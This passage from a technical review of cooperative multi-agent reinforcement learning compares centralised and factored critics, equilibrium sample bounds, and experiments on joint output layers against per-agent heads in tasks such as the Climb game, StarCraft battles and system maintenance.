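Centralising the critic does improve the critic's own training. In the all-1 game, the joint action fully determines the reward, so one success reveals the value of the winning joint action. A critic that receives only one agent's action has to average over many trials. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as a trade-off in which centralised critics give less biased values but higher-variance policy updates. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proves the variance result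 for history-based critics and adds that critics using only the state can give biased gradients.

Knowledge of the task can reduce the noise further. In *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Yang and Liu (2026) use engineering models that specify an efficient state of the whole system, such as a balanced load across servers. If a server is above its target load, an agent that sends a job there receives a negative signal that doesn't depend on what distant agents did. Training mixes this signal with the ordinary advantage. On cloud scheduling and power dispatch, the method converged within 10 episodes on average, with teams of up to 1,500 agents.

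Yang and Liu's theory assumes that moving towards the target state always improves the team's return. This gives the learner a useful direction before it has found a good joint action, unlike in the single-reward problem. They also write that noise from other agents still grows with team size in COMA. Kuba and colleagues' bound rules out this growth for an exact critic, though it may occur with a learned one.

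### Factored and undivided critics

*FACMAC* (Peng, Rashid and colleagues, 2020) builds structure into the critic itself. It replaces MADDPG's critics with one that computes a value for each agent and combines these values with a monotonic mixing network, as QMIX does. Because an actor chooses the actions, the critic's maximum does not have to be easy to find, so the mixing network can also be non-monotonic.

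FACMAC also replaces MADDPG's actor update with the one from centralised DDPG, which uses every agent's current choice. To separate the effects of the two changes, Peng and colleagues also trained a version with the factored critic and MADDPG's update. This version did significantly better than MADDPG in both StarCraft battles tested. Giving MADDPG the new update instead helped in one battle, but in the harder one MADDPG learned nothing useful with either update.

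FACMAC's advantage generally grew with the size of the problem. In a pursuit task, MADDPG did poorly with six and nine agents, which mostly chased one another instead of the prey. Peng and colleagues point out that MADDPG's critic receives all the observations in one long list, so these results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the number of joint actions. A battle with only two agents is somewhat more informative, although its 64 enemies also make the observations longer. Each agent can attack any of the enemies, which alone gives 4,096 joint actions, and MADDPG again did significantly worse than FACMAC.

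FACMAC uses straight-through Gumbel-Softmax in StarCraft, yet it won every test game in a 24-agent battle where QMIX did poorly, which further suggests that the relaxation was not the main reason for MADDPG's poor results elsewhere. On the continuous tasks, FACMAC performed about as well as a value-based method that used the same factored Q-function and an approximate search for the best action. Peng and colleagues conclude that the factored Q-function mattered more on those tasks than the choice between actor-critic and value-based methods.

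The structure has to suit the task. A plain sum of per-agent values scaled better than monotonic mixing in the pursuit task, but did much worse on a simulated humanoid and a ten-agent swimming robot. A non-monotonic critic solved a version of the pursuit task in which FACMAC's usual critic learned nothing useful, but it did significantly worse than the usual critic in the harder StarCraft battles.

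Peng and colleagues say that non-monotonic critics can solve tasks that undivided critics can't. Their results contradict this for one of their two examples, a game in which two agents must raise their actions together along a narrow path. MADDPG got stuck in that game with its original update, but reliably found the best policy when it kept the same undivided critic and used FACMAC's update.

### Learning an equilibrium takes fewer samples

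Some algorithms have sample bounds that don't grow with the product of the agents' action counts, but they are designed to find an equilibrium rather than the best joint action. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) gives a recent example. The agents may have different rewards, and the learner trains in a simulator whose transition probabilities may be slightly wrong. Each agent therefore judges a policy by its worst-case return over all transition probabilities within a set margin of the simulator's.

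The target is a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a rule for recommending joint actions, possibly at random, such that no agent can gain by deciding in advance to ignore its recommendations while the others follow theirs. Up to logarithmic factors, Wang's algorithm needs

S × A* × H⁵D⁴/ε⁴

samples, where S is the number of states, A* is the largest number of actions that any one agent has, H is the number of time steps and ε is the allowed error. D is at most H, and is smaller when every agent allows for larger simulator errors. The earlier bound for the same problem was S × |A₁| × … × |Aₙ| × H³D/ε².

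The new bound is lower when the product of the action counts, divided by A*, exceeds H²D³/ε². With H = 25, D = 2 and ε = 0.1, this threshold is 500,000. If each agent has five actions, the ratio is 25 for three agents and 1,953,125 for ten, so the new bound is lower only in the ten-agent case. The bound is mainly useful for showing how the number of samples scales, since with Wang's explicit constant it exceeds 10¹⁶ samples per state in this example.

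The algorithm works backwards from the last time step. In each state, it repeats the following steps:

1. Each agent draws an action from its own current probabilities.
2. The simulator returns a batch of next states for that joint action.
3. Each agent uses the same batch to estimate its payoff, and adjusts the weight of the action it played.

Each agent needs to know only how well its own actions do on average against what the others are currently doing, so the algorithm never estimates a value for every joint action. To use the result, a coordinator picks one of the past rounds at random, and each agent draws its action independently from the probabilities it used in that round.

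Other results concern Nash equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) covers a class of games that includes those with a shared reward, and shows that the number of iterations needed to approximate such an equilibrium grows only linearly with the number of agents. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) samples k agents from a large population. Its bound on the number of samples depends on k instead of the population size, and one of its error terms shrinks as 1/√k.

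None of this contradicts the limit of (mⁿ + 1)/2 trials, because an equilibrium can be worse than the best joint action, as in the Climb game. Wang assumes that the learner knows the rewards in advance, so the hidden joint action would have to affect the transitions instead. Suppose that only the hidden joint action opens a door to a rewarding state. If at least two of ten agents choose wrongly, no agent can open the door by changing only its own action, so the joint action is an equilibrium with no reward. This is true of 9,765,584 of the 9,765,625 joint actions, so an algorithm could pick one at random, without any trials, and almost certainly have an equilibrium.

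## Experiments comparing joint and per-agent outputs

A controlled test of the output layer would compare two otherwise identical central controllers, one with an output for every joint action and one with a head for each agent. Most published comparisons also change the agents' observations, the number of critics or the size of the hidden layers.

### Early central controllers

Lin and colleagues tested their central controller, which has per-agent heads, on cooperative navigation with three and six agents. They also ran the task with agents of different sizes and speeds. The controller did better than MADDPG in every version, and its advantage seemed to grow with team size. The totals mentioned earlier were about 57,000 episodes for their method and 80,000 to more than 100,000 for MADDPG, but they don't say which team size these figures refer to.

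This comparison has little bearing on output layers, because MADDPG and the controller both have five outputs per agent and use Gumbel-Softmax. They differ in what their actors observe, how many critics they have, and their settings. For example, MADDPG's learning rate was 0.01, ten times the controller's rate with three agents and a hundred times its rate with six.

Lin and colleagues included a joint output layer only in their DQN test. It used three agents, so the DQN had 125 outputs and the VDN had 15, which is too small a difference to test scaling. They wanted to check that separate agents could copy a DQN's behaviour, and they report the results only as learning curves. A test with six agents would have been more informative and still practical, since the joint output layer would have needed 15,625 units and, with their 200 hidden units, about 3.1 million weights.

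A later version of the work, *Decentralized Multi-Agents by Imitation of a Centralized Controller* (Lin, Debord and colleagues, 2021), adds another way to keep the output layer small. The controller moves at most one agent at each time step. With n agents and m actions each, including "do nothing", this leaves n(m − 1) + 1 joint actions. With five actions each, that is 13 for three agents and 41 for ten, few enough for a DQN to evaluate them all and find the exact maximum. However, the agents move more slowly, since each of ten agents would get only 2.5 pushes on average over a 25-step episode. Lin and colleagues report that separate agents could copy this kind of controller too.

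Two years before the first version, Gupta and colleagues, an early source for splitting a controller's output by agent, had found that central control did worse than decentralised control. They compared three arrangements: a central controller with per-agent heads, a separate network for each agent, and one network that all agents share but run on their own observations. They trained all three with trust region policy optimization, a forerunner of PPO that also limits how far each update can change the policy. There were three tasks:

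- In pursuit, eight agents on a 16 × 16 grid try to trap 30 evaders by surrounding them on four sides.
- In waterworld, 16 agents steer towards food and away from poison, and at least eight must cooperate to catch a piece of food.
- In multi-walker, three two-legged robots carry a long package over rough ground.

With ordinary feedforward networks, the central controller did worse than both alternatives on all three tasks. With recurrent networks, the difference between the central controller and the shared network in waterworld was not statistically significant.

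The size of the network may explain part of this. Gupta and colleagues describe a single feedforward design, with hidden layers of 100, 50 and 25 units. For the central controller in pursuit, the last 25 units had to determine 40 outputs, five for each agent, so those outputs could not all vary independently. In waterworld, they had to determine 32 forces. A network for one agent needed only five outputs in pursuit and two in waterworld. But in multi-walker the controller had just 12 outputs and still did worse, so the narrow layer can't be the whole explanation. The joint observations may also have made learning harder, especially in waterworld, where the controller received 3,392 numbers.

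These experiments didn't compare per-agent heads with a joint output layer, which would have needed 390,625 outputs in pursuit. They therefore can't show how much splitting the output by agent helped or hurt, only that a central controller with per-agent heads can perform worse than agents that have less information.

### A joint output layer against independent learners

In *Is an Exponentially Growing Action Space Really That Bad?*, de Kock, Pretorius and Shock (2025) tested joint output layers on much larger sets of joint actions. They compared a centralised version of PPO, which has one output for each joint action, with independent PPO learners.

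De Kock and colleagues began with games that have a payoff for each joint action and nothing to observe. In the Climb game and a variant for larger teams, the central version found the best joint action, while the independent learners learned a worse one. The researchers also varied the number of agents from two to seven, the number of actions from two to eight, and the training budget from 1 million to 200 million steps. As the budget grew, the central version overtook the independent learners and converged to the best joint action.

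A large trial budget is necessary because seven agents with eight actions each have 2,097,152 joint actions. A million uniformly random trials would cover only about 38% of them, while 10 million would cover about 99%.

De Kock and colleagues did not test a central actor with per-agent heads. Because these games give agents nothing to observe, a central actor with independent heads would have no more information than the independent learners and would probably fail in the same way.

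Another of their games, needle in a haystack, tests exploration by placing one good joint action among many poor ones. The independent learners explored about as well as the central version. This fits the earlier argument that finding a single rewarding joint action takes many trials whatever output layer the learner has. Independent learners that stored their policies in tables handled large games better than those that used neural networks, perhaps because the tables had fewer parameters.

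The next tests used tasks with observations: three foraging tasks, three warehouse tasks and three battles in a simplified version of StarCraft, each with a budget of 50 million steps. The central version was competitive in foraging but learned too slowly in the warehouse tasks and the battles. It also needed far more memory in the battles.

De Kock and colleagues attribute both failures to larger sets of actions, which is plausible for the battles but not for the warehouse. A foraging agent has six actions and a warehouse robot has five, so the largest foraging task, with four agents, has 1,296 joint actions, while the four-robot warehouse has 625. The foraging and warehouse tasks also used about the same amount of memory. The warehouse failure is more likely due to rare rewards.

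A rough calculation shows why the battles need so much memory. Each team has five units, so if each unit had ten actions, there would be 100,000 joint actions. An output layer fed by 128 hidden units would then have 12.8 million weights, which take up about 51 megabytes. A training batch of 1,000 observations would also produce 100 million scores, which take up another 400 megabytes, not counting gradients. With per-agent heads, the same batch would produce only 50,000 scores.

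De Kock and colleagues conclude that centralised controllers are effective only in small-scale settings. Their evidence supports this for controllers with a joint output layer. A controller with per-agent heads would avoid the memory problem but might still learn slowly.

### Four agents and a near-optimal reference

*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* comes closer to a controlled comparison, because it includes central controllers with each kind of output. Bhustali and colleagues studied the maintenance of a system with four components. Each component is undamaged, badly damaged or failed, and gets worse at random unless repaired. At each step, the agent responsible for a component can do nothing, repair it or inspect it.

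Repairs cost 50, 30, 80 and 90 for the four components, and inspections cost between 3 and 8. Any repair or inspection also brings a fixed cost of 4, which encourages the agents to act at the same time. The system works as long as at least k components work, and its failure costs 750. It has a lot of redundancy at k = 1, when a single working component is enough, and none at k = 4, when all four must work.

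The controllers receive 12 numbers, the probabilities of the three damage states for each component. They do not observe the damage directly. Three central controllers matter here:

- a DQN with 81 joint outputs;
- a joint actor, which also has 81 outputs, and a critic that estimates the value of the state;
- an actor with independent heads, which has 12 outputs, and the same kind of critic.

Each had ten training runs of 2.5 million steps. For reference, Bhustali and colleagues used a planning algorithm that knows all the probabilities and costs. The table shows the average discounted cost of the best policy from each controller's ten runs, with the excess over the reference in brackets:

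| Components that must work | Reference | Joint DQN | Joint actor | Independent heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 50.41 | 50.81 (0.8%) | 50.89 (1.0%) | 53.83 (6.8%) |
| 2 of 4 | 138.59 | 141.70 (2.2%) | 143.66 (3.7%) | 144.45 (4.2%) |
| 3 of 4 | 303.93 | 312.61 (2.9%) | 311.95 (2.6%) | 311.37 (2.4%) |
| 4 of 4 | 747.54 | 750.20 (0.4%) | 749.90 (0.3%) | 749.57 (0.3%) |

Splitting the output by agent raised costs by about 6% when the system needed only one working component, and made no measurable difference when it needed at least three. All the controllers did much better than the best simple schedule of inspections and repairs, which cost 70.19 in the most redundant system.

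The reference may not be optimal. The planner ran out of time after 48 hours, and in the most redundant system its approximate lower bound on the cost was 43.67, well below 50.41. This affects the percentages but not the ranking of the controllers.

The joint actor was less reliable than the joint DQN, which a comparison of only the best runs does not show. In the most redundant system, all ten joint DQN runs had costs between 50.81 and 51.25. Six joint actor runs had costs between 50.89 and 51.78, but the other four had costs between 53.78 and 53.87, about the same as the ten runs with independent heads, which ranged from 53.83 to 54.16.

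The two groups differ in which components their policies maintain. The cheaper policies maintain components 1 and 2, which have the lowest repair costs, and let the other two fail. The more expensive policies maintain only component 2. A joint output layer therefore made the better policy easier to find but did not guarantee it. The joint DQN, which has no actor, never got stuck on the more expensive policy.

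Independent heads can represent the better policy, because it needs only a fixed joint action for each input, but they failed to learn it. The output heads may not explain the whole gap, because Bhustali and colleagues gave the actor with independent heads 32 units in each hidden layer and the joint actor 64, and the two also had different exploration schedules and replay buffers. But the joint actor's four poor runs suggest that the main problem was a local optimum, not a lack of hidden units.

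The extra information did little to help the best run with independent heads, which had a cost of 53.83. In a decentralised version, where each agent acts only on the probabilities for its own component, the best run had a slightly lower cost of 53.58. But the decentralised runs varied more, and the worst had a cost of 58.61.

### Why redundancy makes coordination harder

Bhustali and colleagues illustrate the effect of redundancy with a one-step game. Two components have failed, and each agent decides whether to repair its own. Suppose that the repairs cost 50 and 30, and that a system failure costs 240. The table gives the cost of each joint action, and the cost according to the closest sum of per-agent values when the data cover all four joint actions equally:

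| Repaired | Cost if one must work | Additive fit | Cost if both must work | Additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 240 | 180 | 240 | 300 |
| Component 1 | 50 | 110 | 290 | 230 |
| Component 2 | 30 | 90 | 270 | 210 |
| Both | 80 | 20 | 80 | 140 |

The additive fit correctly favours repairing both components when both must work. It still favours repairing both when one is enough, although repairing only component 2 would cost 50 less. This error arises because a sum cannot represent one repair making the other unnecessary.

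Bhustali and colleagues prove that a monotonic method such as QMIX cannot represent all four costs correctly when repairing one component is enough. They also state that it cannot represent the best joint action, but it can rank that action, repairing component 2 alone, first if agent 1's individual values favour doing nothing and agent 2's favour repair. This ranking is harder to learn, because with evenly spread data the closest monotonic fit gives all three joint actions that include a repair the same cost, about 53.

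An actor with independent heads can get stuck in a local optimum in this game. Repairing only component 1 costs 50, and neither agent can lower that cost alone, because it rises to 240 if agent 1 stops repairing and to 80 if agent 2 starts. Repairing only component 2 would cost 30. Choosing which component to maintain in the four-component system may create similar local optima.

The same difference is starker in the Climb game. Bhustali and colleagues had the controllers play it 25 times per episode, so the best possible return was 25 × 11 = 275. Over 30 runs, the joint DQN and the joint actor consistently reached 275, while independent heads got stuck at the second-best equilibrium and consistently reached 175, or 7 per play.

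VDN reached at most 150, or 6 per play, and even its best run estimated the value of the joint action worth 11 at −8.95. QMIX occasionally reached 275, but only when the actions it ranked highest happened to be the best ones. With only nine units in this game, the joint output layer had plenty of data for every joint action.

### Six designs and larger sets of joint actions

Flavin and Sen compared six designs: a joint output layer, independent networks, heads on shared hidden layers, additive values as in VDN, monotonic mixing, and autoregressive heads. They combined these with PPO, DQN and soft actor-critic (SAC), an actor-critic method whose reward includes a bonus for random behaviour. The main comparison covered 220 combinations of design, algorithm and task, with five runs each.

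Most of the tasks involve a single agent with several controls, but one is a team task in which particles push boulders onto landmarks. Its harder version has four particles. If those on the left are pushing a boulder to the right, the others should get out of the way instead of pushing back. The table shows how many outputs the discrete versions of the tasks require:

| Task | Action counts | Joint outputs | Outputs with separate heads |
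|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boulders, 4 particles | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 6,561 | 36 |
| Pushing boulders, 2 particles | 9, 9 | 81 | 18 |
| Choosing a target and aiming | 3, 10, 10 | 300 | 23 |
| Jumping between platforms | 3, 10, 10 | 300 | 23 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 3, 3 | 9 | 6 |

With all three algorithms, the joint output layer performed worse than the other designs when averaged over the tasks. Flavin and Sen suggest that this is because most of the tasks have between 300 and about 6,000 joint actions, and the hidden layers may be too small to support so many outputs.

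A joint output layer can produce the same outputs as per-agent heads on hidden layers of the same size. If the weights for each joint action are the sum of the weights for its individual actions, a joint DQN gives the same Q-values as a VDN, and a joint softmax gives the same probabilities as independent heads. Small hidden layers therefore can't explain why the joint layer does worse than the heads.

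A better explanation is a shortage of data for each output, as in Castellini and colleagues' larger games. In the four-particle task, DQN trained on 1 million steps. If the particles acted at random, each joint action would occur about 152 times, spread over all possible positions, while each of the 36 per-agent actions would occur about 111,000 times. In Bhustali and colleagues' maintenance tasks, each of the 81 joint actions would occur about 31,000 times. The two studies are therefore consistent, since the joint output layer did badly only where it had little data for each joint action.

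Autoregressive heads performed best overall, which Flavin and Sen attribute to the heads' ability to take earlier choices into account. But each head in their implementation is a separate network, so the number of weights grows with the number of heads, and some of the gain may come from the extra weights. Independent networks grow in the same way, and they also did well with DQN without seeing one another's choices. Autoregressive heads were less suited to PPO, which worked better with independent heads and a critic with separate outputs for each head.

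### Soft actor-critic with and without Gumbel-Softmax

Flavin and Sen tested two ways of handling discrete actions in SAC. In the first, the actor samples discrete actions with Gumbel-Softmax and passes them to a critic with a single output. In the second, the critic has an output for each discrete action in each head, and the agent samples from a softmax over those outputs, so training never needs a gradient through a discrete choice. If the agent also has continuous actions, the critic takes them as input.

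On tasks that mix discrete and continuous actions, the version without Gumbel-Softmax did better on average, but not on every task. Flavin and Sen recommend neither version as a default. On a small test task described below, the version without Gumbel-Softmax reached a nearly perfect score within a few thousand steps, while the version with it reached only about 50.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation, because the critics have different structures too. Flavin and Sen also found that the Gumbel-Softmax version was sensitive to the target entropy, which sets how random the policy should be. SAC adjusts the size of its entropy bonus to keep the policy close to this target, which they usually set to half the maximum entropy.

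With 300 joint actions, a policy at half the maximum entropy is as random as choosing uniformly among √300, or about 17, of them. That is too random for the aiming task, where only a few joint actions hit a target. An entropy target between 10% and 20% of the maximum, equivalent to two or three equally likely joint actions, worked better. A poor result for discrete SAC may therefore be due to the entropy target rather than the output layer or the gradient estimator.

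### How the critic affects independent heads

The small test task isolates the effect of the critic. An agent has two heads with five actions each. At every step, the state specifies the active head and a target action for each head. The reward is 1 if the active head chooses its target and -1 otherwise, minus 0.1 if the inactive head chooses anything other than its first action. The next state is random, so no action has delayed effects.

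The inactive head has a hard time learning from a shared signal. Its own choice changes the reward by only 0.1, while the active head's choice changes it by 2. Flavin and Sen trained the same PPO actor, with ten outputs, using three kinds of critic. The table gives the average final score over 16 runs of 100,000 steps:

| Critic | Same signal for both heads | Signal weighted by each head's importance |
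|---|---|---|
| One state value | 6.7 | Not applicable |
| State value plus a sum of per-head advantages | 82.3 | 85.9 |
| State value plus a monotonic mix of advantages | 85.3 | 87.4 |

The weights in the last column depend on how much the critic's estimate varies across each head's actions. The weights reduced the noise in the inactive head's signal as intended, but added only two to four points. Most of the gain appeared even when both heads received the same signal. Flavin and Sen explain that the per-head outputs account for the effect of the chosen actions on the reward, which leaves a cleaner estimate of the state's value.

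The task favours these critics because its reward in any given state is exactly a sum of one term per head. A sum would fit less well where the agents' choices depend on each other. On the larger tasks, the factored critics also clearly improved PPO with discrete actions but made little difference with continuous ones.

The same ten outputs scored either 6.7 or more than 80 depending on the critic, so when independent heads do badly in a comparison of output layers, the cause may be how they were trained. Both actors in Bhustali and colleagues' experiments had a critic with a single state value, so the critic does not explain the gap between them, though a factored critic might have narrowed it.

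### Speed while the joint layer fits in memory

A joint output layer needs far more arithmetic than per-agent heads, but Flavin and Sen report that joint designs often produce actions faster than both shared-layer heads and autoregressive heads, as long as the joint design fits in memory. A graphics processor can compute the whole joint layer in one large matrix multiplication. Separate heads may require several small operations, each with a fixed overhead, and autoregressive heads must run one after another.

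No timings were reported for this comparison. The advantage over independent heads also depends on the implementation, because a program can compute all the heads in one multiplication and then split the result. Assuming 256 hidden units, this multiplication would use 9,216 weights in the four-particle task, compared with about 1.7 million for the joint layer. Autoregressive heads can't avoid their delay in this way.

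Any speed advantage ends when the joint layer no longer fits. With ten particles instead of four, it would take about 3.6 terabytes.
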